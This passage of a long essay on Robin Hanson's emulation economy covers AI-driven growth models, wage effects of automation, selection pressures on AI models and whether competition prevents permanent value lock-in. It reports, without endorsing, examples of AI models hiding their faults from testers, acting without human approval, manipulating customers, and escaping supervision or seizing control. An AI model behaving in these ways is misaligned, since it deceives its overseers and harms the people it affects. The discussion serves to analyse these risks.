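with K covering all the inputs that investors can increase. Extra research raises technology A, but ideas get harder to find. With λ for the returns to extra research effort and φ for how quickly ideas get harder, growth keeps accelerating if

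λ/φ + β > 1

They estimate from American data that λ/φ is about 0.32, so β only has to exceed 0.68 for growth to accelerate. In Hanson's cautious model, the exponents on the inputs that investors can increase once machines do every job add up to 0.77. On these figures, if AI also automated research, each doubling of his economy would take less time than the one before, rather than growth settling at a steady 45% a year.

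The second model leaves technology fixed and considers only how quickly AI workers multiply. If c is the cost of building an AI system that does one person's work and s is the share of output that people save and invest, growth exceeds 30% a year when

c ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate c at about $15,000 by comparing a guess at the brain's processing speed (10^15 operations a second) with the price of AI hardware. A saving rate of 20%, which is normal for a rich country, is then enough.

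In the same formula, growth rises fivefold when c falls tenfold. With a saving rate of 20%, the economy would therefore double every month, as Hanson forecasts, only once an AI worker cost a little over $100. That assumes factories can keep using more workers productively. The physical estimates of four to eight months per doubling make this doubtful, since equipment takes time to build however cheap labour is.

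Erdil and Besiroglu consider whether regulation, scarce energy or a preference for human services could prevent explosive growth from AI. They judge none of these objections decisive, and think widespread automation followed by such growth is about as likely as not this century. One of the most important conditions for this growth is how complete the automation is. They cite work by Philippe Aghion and colleagues in which a few essential tasks that are hard to improve limit the whole economy's growth, even when machines do nearly everything else.

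### Why human wages could rise or fall

Full automation makes output rise and labour's share of it fall in almost any economic model. Since the wage depends on both, it could go either way. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, works through the cases, starting with the simplest, in which all labour is alike and so is all capital:

| If all inputs double, output | Machines can do everything, but people still add something different | Machines and people are interchangeable |
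|---|---|---|
| Less than doubles | Unclear | Wages fall |
| Doubles | Wages rise | Unclear |
| More than doubles | Wages rise | Wages rise |

The middle row contains the surprising case. Suppose output is

Y = (√K + √L)²

Output Y equals capital K when nobody works, so machines alone can produce any amount. The wage, which is what one more worker adds to output, is 1 + √(K/L), so it rises with capital per worker. With 100 units of capital per worker, the wage is 11 and labour receives 9% of output. With 10,000 units, the wage is 101 and labour's share is 1%, and output would fall by only about 2% if everyone stopped working.

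That result depends on all capital being of one kind. If some machines work alone and others are tools for people, investors buy whichever kind earns more. Wages rise if both kinds improve at the same rate, but if the stand-alone machines improve much faster, investors stop buying tools for people and wages fall towards zero. Trammell doesn't predict whether wages would rise or fall, but he says this shift of investment might leave him more pessimistic than Matthew Barnett, who considers wages below subsistence plausible in his own article. Workers also differ, so AI could raise pay for one skill and lower it for nearly everyone else.

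He disputes a calculation by Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages level off at a low value once machines can fully replace people. That value depends on which features of today's production they hold fixed while making machines better substitutes, and he sees no reason to prefer the ones they chose.

Hanson's rule that the wage equals the rent of a machine still holds for interchangeable workers. If hardware costs $15,000 per worker and investors need a return of 50% a year to cover interest and the hardware's falling price, the rent would be $7,500 a year. Wages in rich countries would then collapse in any job that AI could do completely. Whether many such jobs exist depends on AI's abilities, which growth theory can't predict.

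### What happened in 2026

The price of AI work is falling much faster than computer prices did in Hanson's 1998 example, where they halved every two years. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, or by half roughly every three months. At that rate, Hanson's formula implies that the economy would double in less than three months if machines could do every job. The economist Steve Hanke argues in TechSpot's *Economist Steve Hanke says AI won't destroy most jobs* (2026) that AI costs more than hiring people. At the current pace, though, AI that costs ten times the human wage for a job today would cost less than that wage within a year.

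Tests are easier than jobs, though. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) calls the use of ever more complex benchmarks to predict automation fundamentally flawed. The Remote Labor Index is a better guide. It gives AI freelance projects that clients paid for and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. All the wage and growth forecasts assume that software can take over whole jobs. That is quickly becoming true for work done on a computer, but the best model still fails on most of the projects, and the index leaves out physical work.

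Teams of copies already do large projects. In September Anthropic published a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of agents, directed by one researcher, had written in 11 days. A month later Axiom Math announced that dozens of agents had checked the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of about 15,000 pages, in 24 days. These results support Hanson's forecast that firms would expand a good worker into a team almost at once. They are weaker evidence for his forecast that copied teams would quickly displace whole companies, because the agents could use a proof checker to confirm exactly when they had succeeded. In its exhibits for 2026, 80,000 Hours says that AI "still struggles to run a business".

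AI's effect on AI research would affect how long any era of copyable workers lasted and whether growth accelerated. Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, reports that Korinek, who now leads research at Anthropic, thinks full automation of AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Google DeepMind, however, reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up, though AI wrote most of its production code. It said people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

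A test by Epoch AI the same month helps explain the difference. Models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. AI can evidently do much of a laboratory's work before it can come up with the ideas. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, about twice its author's earlier estimate. Hanson's expectation that AI would improve only a little faster than the rest of the economy looks much less likely to be right than it did in 2016, but nobody has refuted it yet.

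Employment has weakened in some jobs but has not collapsed. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported in November that American white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France found less permanent hiring of young people in exposed occupations but no discernible fall in their total number of jobs. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure.

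These figures are little guide to wages in a fully automated economy, because employers still need people for most work. They fit the gradual version of Hanson's model better, in which machines take over one kind of job after another. Even within a single occupation, pay and employment can move in opposite directions. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, found that over about 40 years of computerisation, accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% while their employment fell by 32%, as the work became more specialised. Frazier and Turan (2026) discuss forecasts that AI will likewise lead to fewer jobs at higher pay. The median forecast on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* is that American employment will be 4% lower in 2035, which is far from an emulation economy. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* explains that most people in the debate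 expect a moderate disruption first and disagree about whether AI will then do essentially all work.

### Selfish machines or domesticated ones

Hanson expected selection to favour ems who made good use of copies of themselves. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, makes a more pessimistic argument about AI models. Natural selection requires that variants differ, that later variants resemble earlier ones, and that the differences affect how widely each variant spreads. AI models meet all three conditions because developers produce many versions, build new ones from old ones, and drop those that lose customers.

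Hendrycks calls a model "selfish" if it behaves in ways that spread models like it at the expense of others, whether or not it wants anything. For example, a company might let its model act without asking for approval. The model works faster, the company wins customers, and its rivals have to loosen their own controls. Or a developer might retrain a model that shows its faults during testing and release one that hides them. Kinship and the exchange of favours make animals and people cooperate, but Hendrycks doubts that either would protect humans, who are not the models' kin and may soon have little to offer them.

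In a 2024 reply, *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI models meet the minimal definition of natural selection, but argue that selection becomes less Darwinian the more an intelligent agent directs it. Wolves had to look after themselves, whereas breeders chose which dogs would reproduce and often chose docile ones. Developers and customers choose AI models in a similar way and have strong reasons to prefer obedience, so even fierce competition can produce docile models. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selection could make AI models very dangerous if they went "feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

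The comparison with breeding describes the present market well. No model decides how many copies of it will run, and a developer can train for obedience directly instead of waiting for it to appear. But breeders can only select for traits they can observe, so the objection doesn't answer Hendrycks's example of a model that hides its faults. Domestication also serves the owner, not necessarily the other people a model affects. A company could profit from a perfectly obedient model that manipulates the company's customers.

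The strength of selection would depend partly on the number of developers. In the interview with Info-Tech, Hanson says that evolution works well when there are many competing variants, success depends strongly on being well adapted, and neither the environment nor the variants change too fast at random. He was talking about human cultures, of which he thinks too few remain, but an industry with a handful of developers also has too few variants. Competition could still improve their products quickly, but the character of most AI workers would depend on a few companies' decisions, and a bad decision that all of them shared might go uncorrected for a long time.

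Hanson is less troubled than Hendrycks by where selection leads. He calls AIs our descendants in the strict Darwinian sense, because they will share features with us that we caused them to have, and he thinks people should be as indulgent towards them as towards strange grandchildren. Boudry and Friederich's reassurance depends on humans continuing to choose which models get copied. People at Anthropic still supervise that work, but the company estimates that Claude already leads about a quarter of the research that produces its successors.

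## The argument that continued competition prevents permanent lock-in

Hanson's scenario is full of rivals, and rivals undo one another's plans. If they went on doing so after copyable workers arrived, no government, company or clan could make its values last forever. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Several independent powers remain after copyable workers arrive.
2. Wealth and power go to those who compete best.
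3. An agent's values affect how well it competes.
4. Passing values on perfectly to copies and successors has a competitive cost.
5. So the values that hold power keep changing, and nothing that anyone chooses now is fixed for good.

Rivalry and selection alone would change values only up to a point. If hard-working clans always beat leisure-loving ones, a love of work spreads until every powerful clan has it, and then the change stops. Values keep changing because passing them on perfectly takes resources, so some successors differ from their makers and give competition new variants to select from.

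New variants don't prevent lock-in if the same values always win, since competition would remove each variant soon after it appeared. The argument therefore also needs the premise that what wins keeps changing. New technology or cyclical rivalries could cause such changes. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, doubts that there is any single scale of competitiveness, since a shark beats a gorilla in the water and loses to it on land. Among ems, clans that cheat might beat clans that trust everyone but lose to clans that check every deal. Trusting clans might then beat the checkers because they don't spend resources on checking.

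### What could freeze

Besides rulers, values and institutions, technology and living standards could also stop changing. Hanson's scenario has different implications for each:

| What might freeze | What happens in the em era | What could freeze it |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers and owners | Leading firms can fall within months, but leading clans mostly keep their places | One power defeats the rest, or defences become too strong to overcome |
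| Values | A large shift at the start and probably little afterwards | Competition settles on the fittest values, or the powerful copy theirs exactly |
| Institutions | Firms and their methods change quickly, while markets, property and debt continue | Technology stops changing, and the most competitive arrangements spread everywhere |
| Technology | It keeps improving, though more growth than today comes from adding workers | Nothing important is left to discover |
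| Workers' living standards | Wages stay near subsistence throughout | Unrestricted copying is enough |

Competition causes turnover among firms and also keeps wages constant. A kilo-em could live through a thousand years in which every employer she had known disappeared, and none of them would have paid her much more than her running costs.

Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives a more general reason to expect low incomes to last. If a fixed amount of resources can yield only a limited amount of wealth, income per person must eventually stop growing. Population growth could then bring it back down to subsistence. On this view, the two centuries since the industrial revolution are a short break in a long history of poverty. The argument would apply to any population that can keep growing, whether it consists of ems or not.

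Under some definitions, lock-in can occur despite constant change. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, uses a definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They count a feature of the world as locked in at some moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. Suppose nobody could ever catch up with the clans of the first few dozen people scanned. Those clans might keep overtaking one another forever, but the people who chose whom to scan would already have fixed the list of possible winners.

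### What it would mean for the present century

People who expect lock-in soon often conclude that our century matters more than any other. MacAskill (2020), in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, made this claim precise enough to test. He measures a time's influence by how much expected good a person can do then by spending a unit of resources directly rather than investing it. Our time might stand out because we could soon invent a technology that keeps its owners' values dominant indefinitely, or because we are unusually likely to go extinct. Continued competition would weaken the first reason but not affect the second.

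The long-run importance of today's choices would depend on how quickly competition undid their effects. Suppose a decision made now improves the coming century by some amount, and competition halves the remaining effect in every later century. The total benefit is then 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 times the first century's benefit. If the effect is permanent, and civilisation lasts for the billion years or so that the Earth stays habitable, the total is ten million times the first century's benefit, so permanence accounts for most of the difference between an ordinary century and a uniquely influential one.

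In 2020 MacAskill thought it quite unlikely that people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance that a randomly chosen person is among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. He considered informal arguments about AI far too weak to overcome such odds. He also expected later generations to know more than we do, just as we know more than a European of 1600 who believed that witches could summon storms, so it might be better to invest money for them to use. At a return of 5% a year, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. In an economy that doubled every month, an investment that kept pace would grow that much in about 14 months.

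In *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) found a flaw in the argument from numbers. MacAskill had assumed that humanity would survive to produce an enormous population, but many people think this century matters precisely because humanity might not survive. If N is the number of people from now on, in millions, the chance of being among the million most influential is the average of 1/N across possible futures, weighted by their probability. Futures with few people dominate that average. A 10% chance that today's 7.7 billion people are the last generation raises the chance of being among the million most influential to at least one in 77,000.

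Mogensen also complained that MacAskill never clearly distinguishes spending from investing. MacAskill counts time spent increasing the number of impartial altruists as investment, but seems to count other lasting changes in values as direct influence. This ambiguity would matter a great deal in an emulation economy. Someone who pays to scan a generous lawyer, whose copies later run half the legal profession, has certainly affected the future. Whether that makes the present an influential time depends on whether the scan counts as spending or investing.

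MacAskill has since changed his mind. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that reasoning from underlying mechanisms had worked better than reasoning from long-run averages on Covid, solar power and AI. He now thinks the next five to ten years are special because spending on AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, a change that can happen only once. In the 2025 essay for Forethought, he expects the variance in the future's value (how widely the possible outcomes are spread) to fall by about a third this century, a strong claim that still leaves two-thirds of the variance for later. Most of that fall would come from something other than extinction or an AI takeover.

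### Hanson's reply to MacAskill

MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* warned that AI or ems could let some group fix its values permanently, because software can copy itself and need not die. Hanson reviewed the book that year in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* and objected that it treated two different processes as one. In the first, a power with stable values might take over the world and suppress all deviation. In the second, competition might continue without anyone taking over and gradually make the fittest values the most common.

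Hanson argues that immortality wouldn't guarantee a takeover, because immortals can still have rivals. Until recently, biologists thought that individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete fiercely. He also denies that immortality keeps values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, yet their values often change a great deal, and people's values change within a single lifetime. Software doesn't die either, but programmers keep altering it, and it becomes harder to adapt as it ages.

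These examples show that immortality is not enough for permanent lock-in, but they don't show that stable values are impossible. A firm changes partly because new people replace staff who leave, which need not happen in a clan that restarts the same person for every job. A program that nobody edits is the same after fifty years, and becomes useless because the machines and programs around it have changed. Software therefore supports the claim that staying the same is a competitive disadvantage, but only while the surroundings keep changing.

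Hanson thinks that only one scenario in MacAskill's book could produce a permanent takeover, the one in which a single AI rapidly becomes more capable than everyone else combined, and he has long doubted that this will happen. He adds that even a power that ruled the Earth for a very long time would meet competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. Carlsmith is less sure. He thinks the more natural explanation for the absence of visible aliens is that life is extremely rare, in which case there may be nobody within reach to compete with.

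MacAskill and Hanson disagree most about the remedy. MacAskill wants a "long reflection", a safe and stable period, possibly lasting centuries, in which people work out what a good society is before they do anything irreversible. He also suggests international rules to keep any one country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law limits companies. He admits that this is paradoxical, since people would have to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to protect the reflection would also be strong enough to freeze values. He thinks many people want such a power because they believe they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose an open competition.

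Hanson concedes that competition "may produce a value convergence in the long run", though he expects convergence to come much faster if central organisations regulate competition. But even if convergence is slow, the conclusion that values keep changing is false if the fittest values eventually win everywhere and nothing can displace them.

The concession is less of a problem for the claim that our century is not uniquely influential. If only one set of values is fittest, competition will arrive at it whatever anyone does now, and today's choices affect only what happens along the way. Those choices would matter much more if competition could settle on any of several sets of values. Agents mostly have to adapt to other agents, so a trait can survive simply because everyone around already has it. For example, a world of clans that punish debtors and a world of clans that forgive them might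 both be stable, and an early majority could decide which one lasts.

### Would values still affect who wins?

Once software can design its own successors, values could develop in three broad ways. A single system might improve itself so fast that it takes over and keeps its original goals. Many systems might share the economy, each building successors with exactly its own values, so that the initial distribution of values persists. Or many systems might compete but be unable to pass on their values perfectly, so that values keep drifting and competition keeps selecting among them.

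A world of perfect successors is the hardest of these cases for the argument, because it has many rivals but no change in values. Customers could switch clans every week while each clan's values stayed the same. Whether competition would leave values unchanged depends on an exchange of three arguments. Suppose a contract lawyer's em clan hopes to give up law for music one day, and someone offers it a new tweak that improves lawyers' concentration but might dull their feeling for music.

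The first argument is that clans with competitive values win. A rival clan that loves legal work accepts the tweak, while the musical clan refuses it. Suppose the two clans start with equal wealth, and the tweak makes a clan's wealth grow 10% more each time the economy doubles. After 24 doublings, which take two years at Hanson's pace, the musical clan has 1/1.1²⁴ of its rival's wealth, or about a tenth.

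The reply is that a patient clan can use the tweak while the competition lasts, save its earnings, and spend them on music once it is secure. Carlsmith discusses this idea as the "strategy-stealing assumption", the AI researcher Paul Christiano's name for it. In Carlsmith's example, a utilitarian competes with a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. The utilitarian does everything the machine does until the competition ends, then makes happy beings instead of paperclips. If every agent can copy the best strategy, values no longer affect who wins.

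The counter-reply is that the musical clan must check that its tweaked copies still care about music, while a clan that doesn't mind what its successors want can skip the checks. Carlsmith includes this advantage among the ways strategy-stealing could fail. Copying makes the checks easier, since the clan can give the tweak to a few kilo-ems and watch them for 83 subjective years in a month. But a rival that skips the checks can use the tweak during that month.

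How far this delay sets the careful clan back depends on how often new tweaks arrive. If there is only one, and the checks take as long as one doubling of the economy, the careful clan ends up 9% poorer than its rival and falls no further behind. If an equally good tweak comes with every doubling, the careful clan is always one tweak behind. After 24 doublings it has a tenth of its rival's wealth, no more than if it had refused a single tweak forever.

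The careless clan takes a risk too. Let g be the extra growth it gets at each doubling by skipping the checks, and p the chance that an unchecked tweak replaces its values. The wealth that its original values can expect to control grows faster than the careful clan's if

(1 + g)(1 − p) > 1

With g at 10% and p at 5%, the left side is 1.045. After 24 doublings, a careless clan's original values have, on average, nearly three times as much wealth behind them as they would under a careful policy, although the chance that they have survived at all is only 29%. If each tweak adds just 1% to growth, the left side is about 0.96, and the average falls to 37% of what a careful policy would give.

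Competition therefore rewards both indifference to one's successors and faithful copying, because agents whose successors resemble them have more successors like themselves. It probably leads to an intermediate level of faithfulness, which is higher when improvements are small or rare. If useful tweaks are as rare as Hanson expects, em clans could be careful for most of the era without falling behind. AI developers have more reason to hurry, because a better model can replace theirs within months. So the claim that faithfulness is a competitive disadvantage is more convincing for AI models than for ems.

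Clans that care about their values could also agree to wait. If the musical clan and a clan that loves gardening both worry about the tweak, each would prefer that everyone test it first, and a contract might achieve that. But a clan that values only its own growth gains nothing from such a deal. Carlsmith argues more generally that agents can negotiate their way out of a race they would all rather avoid, but not when one of them wants the race itself. To stop that agent, the others would have to use force or prevent anyone from creating it, and he finds the powers this would require frightening.

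### A future that nobody chose

If competition does prevent values from being fixed, it may also prevent anyone from choosing how they change. Assadi calls this an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is farming, which produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering did. Farmers therefore became more numerous and usually won fights over territory with foragers, though early farmers were less well nourished and had more diseases. Few foragers would have chosen this change, but within a few thousand years almost everyone had become a farmer or was descended from farmers.

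Assadi thinks three things could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that help people compete but nobody wants. Several powers could agree to restrain themselves. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a group could ignore its competitors, as hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands could until farmers had ships good enough to reach them.

A world government might arise by conquest if one country's economy suddenly grew much faster than the others. Assadi points out that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and that a similar jump could take a country from 15% to near-total dominance. Hanson's growth rate makes this danger worse. If a country with 15% of world output started doubling its output every month while the rest of the world grew at its old pace, its share would reach 59% after three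 months and 92% after six. The first premise, that several powers remain, therefore holds only if other countries start growing as fast within a few months, or have weapons that can protect even a very small economy. North Korea, with about a twentieth of South Korea's output, shows that such protection is possible.

Voluntary restraint can work without a central authority. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey stopped overfishing by numbering the fishing spots, drawing lots for them and each moving to the next spot every day, so that they could watch one another. Agreements between states about software would be harder to check. Assadi describes a 2015 contest in which programmers hid cheats in innocent-looking code for a nuclear disarmament treaty. The winning program could make an object with very little nuclear material pass as a warhead. AI systems might coordinate better if they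 could read one another's code, but he doubts that trained neural networks would be that transparent.

Assadi turns the three safeguards into a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither)

Someone who puts each factor at 50% gets a probability of at least 12.5%. To bring that lower bound below 1% with equal confidence in each safeguard, she would have to be more than 78% sure that each one would work, even if the earlier ones had failed. The formula assumes that competition inevitably decides the future if all three safeguards are missing, and that humanity doesn't go extinct first. It shows how much confidence is needed to dismiss the possibility, but doesn't provide an estimate of its own.

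The paper supports half of the case against lock-in by arguing that, without a safeguard, nobody alive today can dictate the long-run future. But Assadi also describes how an evolutionary future could become static. If technology eventually stops advancing, the practices that are most competitive at that level of technology may stay dominant indefinitely. He suggests that technology now changes too quickly for any institution to win everywhere before conditions change again. If change slowed, the most competitive institutions would have time to spread everywhere, and today's variety could disappear.

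A strong advantage for defence could bring a different kind of freeze. It would let a group live as it liked, but it would also let every power keep whatever it held when the advantage began. Forethought gives the example of easily defended star systems, where the first settlers could hold their territory forever and make the balance of power from the first years of space travel permanent. Such a world would have many independent powers, but they could no longer gain territory by competing better.

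### Rivalry in one era and rivalry without end

Hanson's scenario suggests that firms and clans would still be competing at the end of an em era lasting a year or two. That is some evidence against the fear that whoever holds power when copyable workers arrive will keep it permanently. But it doesn't show that "nothing chosen now is fixed for good", because that claim covers all later times and the em era is a very small part of them.

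Past turmoil is a poor guide to such long periods. MacAskill compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably for a while and then settles in one slot. He also thinks a temporary hold on power could become permanent. A government that was secure for ten years might use that time to make itself secure for another twenty, and then use those twenty to gain forty more. If so, the events that lead to lock-in could happen during the em era, even while competition seemed as strong as ever.

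If a freeze can be permanent, even a small risk of one in each era makes it likely eventually, unless that risk keeps falling. If competition has a 10% chance of ending for good in each era, whether through conquest, convergence or unbeatable defences, it has a 90% chance of surviving one era but only a 12% chance of surviving twenty. The risk might keep falling if, for instance, civilisation had spread too far for anyone to control, and competition would then have a better chance of lasting indefinitely.

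A freeze that can break may also be temporary. Assadi points out that a world government might rule for a million years and then split into competing states. It would have governed for about a thousandth of the time that the Earth will remain habitable, leaving most of the future to its successors. No human regime has lasted nearly that long, though past regimes could not staff themselves with copies of their founders.

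## How copying could preserve values and concentrate power

Many emperors and dictators must have wanted their societies to stay exactly as they were, and Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in "most important century"*, asks what stopped them. Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, lists six causes of change. He thinks a society of "digital people", his term for people who exist as software, could largely remove all of them except attack from outside:

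| What changed societies in the past | What could remove it |
|---|---|
| Rulers grow old and die, and their heirs rule differently | Software does not age |
| Each generation replaces the one before | A population that has filled all its hardware can stay the same indefinitely |
| Governments cannot see or control most of what happens | Whoever runs the servers can watch everyone on them, and leaders can copy themselves to do the watching |
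| The climate changes or resources run short | Digital people need few resources, and better technology protects the supply |
| Governments keep trying to improve people's lives | Less remains to improve, so a government may prefer to leave things alone |
| Other societies attack | Perhaps nothing |

In an extreme case, a government could program a virtual world to reset itself whenever some key feature changed.

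Hanson had already raised the threat of attack when he criticized Karnofsky, who accepts that it might keep the world changing. But Karnofsky also sees ways the threat could end. Whoever first automated research might gain the equivalent of a centuries-long technological lead within months, or the major powers might divide up the galaxy by treaty. Even if rivalry lasted, it could have a predictable result, with the most ambitious and hardest-working minds filling most of the galaxy. He suspects that people who want a truly open future might have to protect diversity deliberately.

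Karnofsky called his own treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and pointed readers to informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) later made the case at length in *AGI and Lock-In*. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it technically possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They do not claim that anyone is likely to build such an institution.

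### Storing an aim and consulting it later

An institution that wants to keep its aims has to record them in enough detail to apply them to situations its founders did not foresee. Writing does this poorly. The Bible, for example, does not record enough of its writers' views to show what they would think of a new technology. A saved mind could answer such questions. The founders of a state could store brain emulations of themselves, or spend years explaining to an AI how they would want it to judge borderline cases. The aim could be almost anything, such as making decisions democratically, banning certain weapons or honouring a particular religion.

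Keeping the file intact is the easy part. Suppose a saved mind takes up 10^16 bits, a little over a petabyte, and each bit has a one in ten billion chance of flipping on any given day. Every day a machine compares all the copies and restores each bit to the majority value. With five copies, a bit goes wrong only if three copies of it flip on the same day, and the chance of that is about

10 × (10^−10)^3 = 10^−29

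After a billion years, a single unprotected copy would be noise. With three copies, about 100 million bits would be wrong, or one in every 100 million. With five copies, the chance of even one wrong bit would be about 4%, and with seven, about one in 80 billion. The same method can protect computations if several machines perform each step and pass on the most common result.

This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent, but an earthquake could destroy every copy in a data centre at once. The institution would therefore keep copies in many places and replace each one it lost. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all.

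Error correction prevents hardware mistakes, but a mind can still change its values through learning and reasoning. For example, an em whose job is to protect democracy might read five centuries of news and come to believe that elections are obsolete. The founders would say that something had gone wrong, even though the hardware had made no errors.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution should start a fresh copy of the founder from the file for every important decision and tell the copy only what the case requires. Suppose two ems have merged into one mind, and the state must decide whether the merged mind has one vote or two. The state could wake a hundred copies of the founder and present the evidence to them in different orders. The copies could also advise on how to brief one another and then discuss the case together. If their verdicts depended on the order in which they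 heard the arguments, those verdicts would reflect the briefing process as well as the founder's values.

Fresh copies could also supervise experienced ones. If a fresh copy hears a fair summary of what her experienced sibling believes, and is sure that those beliefs break a rule she never wanted broken, the sibling has probably drifted. Most routine work could go to copies who are often reset to a tested state and who ask the central judges when unsure. Researchers are harder to reset because they may need months of accumulated knowledge. Supervisors who had spent much less time on the problem could approve each new insight or design before anyone used it.

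Some questions might still divide the copies, however carefully the institution briefed them. It could then choose a safe but imperfect option and keep its staff away from the question in future. A government that feared value drift enough could stop philosophy, and even technological progress, to prevent new dilemmas. But stopping technology too early would keep the institution from lasting very long, because its society could not leave the Earth before the planet became uninhabitable.

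Moral reflection could also limit which values last. People who reflect long enough might all reach similar moral conclusions, wherever they started. If so, only institutions that forbade open-ended reflection could keep what was distinctive about their original aims. Frequent resets would also raise severe ethical problems if the staff were ems or other beings with interests of their own, although that might not deter an unscrupulous ruler.

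### The need for a dominant power

These methods protect an institution from problems with its own staff and equipment. Finnveden and colleagues argue that it could also survive its enemies if it starts with uncontested military and economic dominance, can produce any number of loyal agents, and tries to keep its power.

Outside influence has ended many attempts to preserve a social order. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, but its government took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Other countries defeated Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years. The death of rulers may have mattered less. Caplan argued that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, but Anders Sandberg's analysis suggests that the average dictator would rule only four years longer without ageing. If Sandberg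 is right, most dictators lose power for reasons other than ageing.

A dominant institution could use surveillance to deal with rebels. In 2022, eight computer chips that together did roughly as many operations per second as a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. Using that much hardware to run an AI watcher for each of eight billion people, day and night, would have cost about $700 trillion a year, around seven times the output of the whole world. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, this would fall to $7 trillion. Watching independent ems would be a heavier burden. A human-level watcher costs about as much to run as the em it watches, so full surveillance could take up half of all em hardware.

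Finnveden and colleagues doubt that so much would be necessary. The institution would mainly have to stop others from acquiring very destructive weapons, building a rival power or escaping into space. If loyal AI did all the institution's essential work, the institution might not need to control what people said, because critics could not strike or persuade the army to change sides.

Dominance also makes faithful successors easier to produce. Developers cannot yet guarantee that an AI has the aims they intended, and in a competitive economy a clan that carefully checks its improved copies can fall behind one that doesn't. A dominant institution could ban careless competitors and test its successors for as long as it liked. It could also settle for human-level AI instead of the most capable system possible. The methods therefore show how an already dominant power could keep its values, but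 not that any power would become dominant.

The paper's authors think their arguments about storage and keeping dominance are solid, but they are less certain that anyone could rule out every source of drift. They are especially confident that a stagnant civilisation could last millions of years on Earth, and they don't see natural disasters as a serious obstacle. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that natural catastrophes have about a one in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction or permanent collapse this century. Even if that risk stayed constant, a civilisation would have a 37% chance of lasting a million years, and one made of software could survive without crops or sunlight. They consider aliens the most likely exception to long-term dominance, since aliens might already be stronger when the two civilisations met.

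### Freezing values in part of the world

A single country could use the same methods within its borders. In his 2025 essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes a constitution enforced by AI, in which the police and army are machines that refuse illegal orders. In a dispute over a clause, the country could reload and consult the AI that first learned the constitution, as if the US Supreme Court could consult James Madison and Alexander Hamilton. The constitution would affect the whole long-run future if the country later became dominant, or even if it only kept a stable share of world power.

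Two countries could also bind themselves permanently by treaty if all the military and police machines in both were built to obey it. Each side would have to inspect the other's machines well enough to trust them. Such a treaty might be worth having because it could spare both countries a war, but it might also make a bargain between today's governments permanent for people who had no part in it.

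MacAskill is most interested in how values persist, which does not require an immortal ruler. Parents have never been able to choose exactly what their children will believe, but if most new minds are AIs, someone will choose their preferences. A dictator could create a population that sincerely approves of him, and would then not need secret police. Values could also persist without a dictator if developers everywhere gave new minds the moral opinions of the day. Max Planck thought that science advances partly because older scientists die and younger ones hold different views. If morality advances in the same way, designing new minds to agree with older ones could stop moral progress.

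People might also freeze their own values. A believer could alter her mind so that no evidence would shake her faith, and neighbours might expect one another to do the same as a sign of loyalty. This would be easier for an em than for a biological human once people understood em minds well enough to edit them, but Hanson does not expect that understanding soon.

MacAskill imagines Stalin as an upload in the 1950s, with copies in every seat of the Politburo and throughout the police and army. He thinks such a regime could last indefinitely without outside interference. But copies of an ambitious man might each want to give the orders. Finnveden and colleagues argue more generally that people's goals are partly about themselves, so copies of one person could come into conflict as each pursued its own happiness. A copied government would be stable only if its members cared more about the group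 than about their own positions.

### Copies that accept deletion

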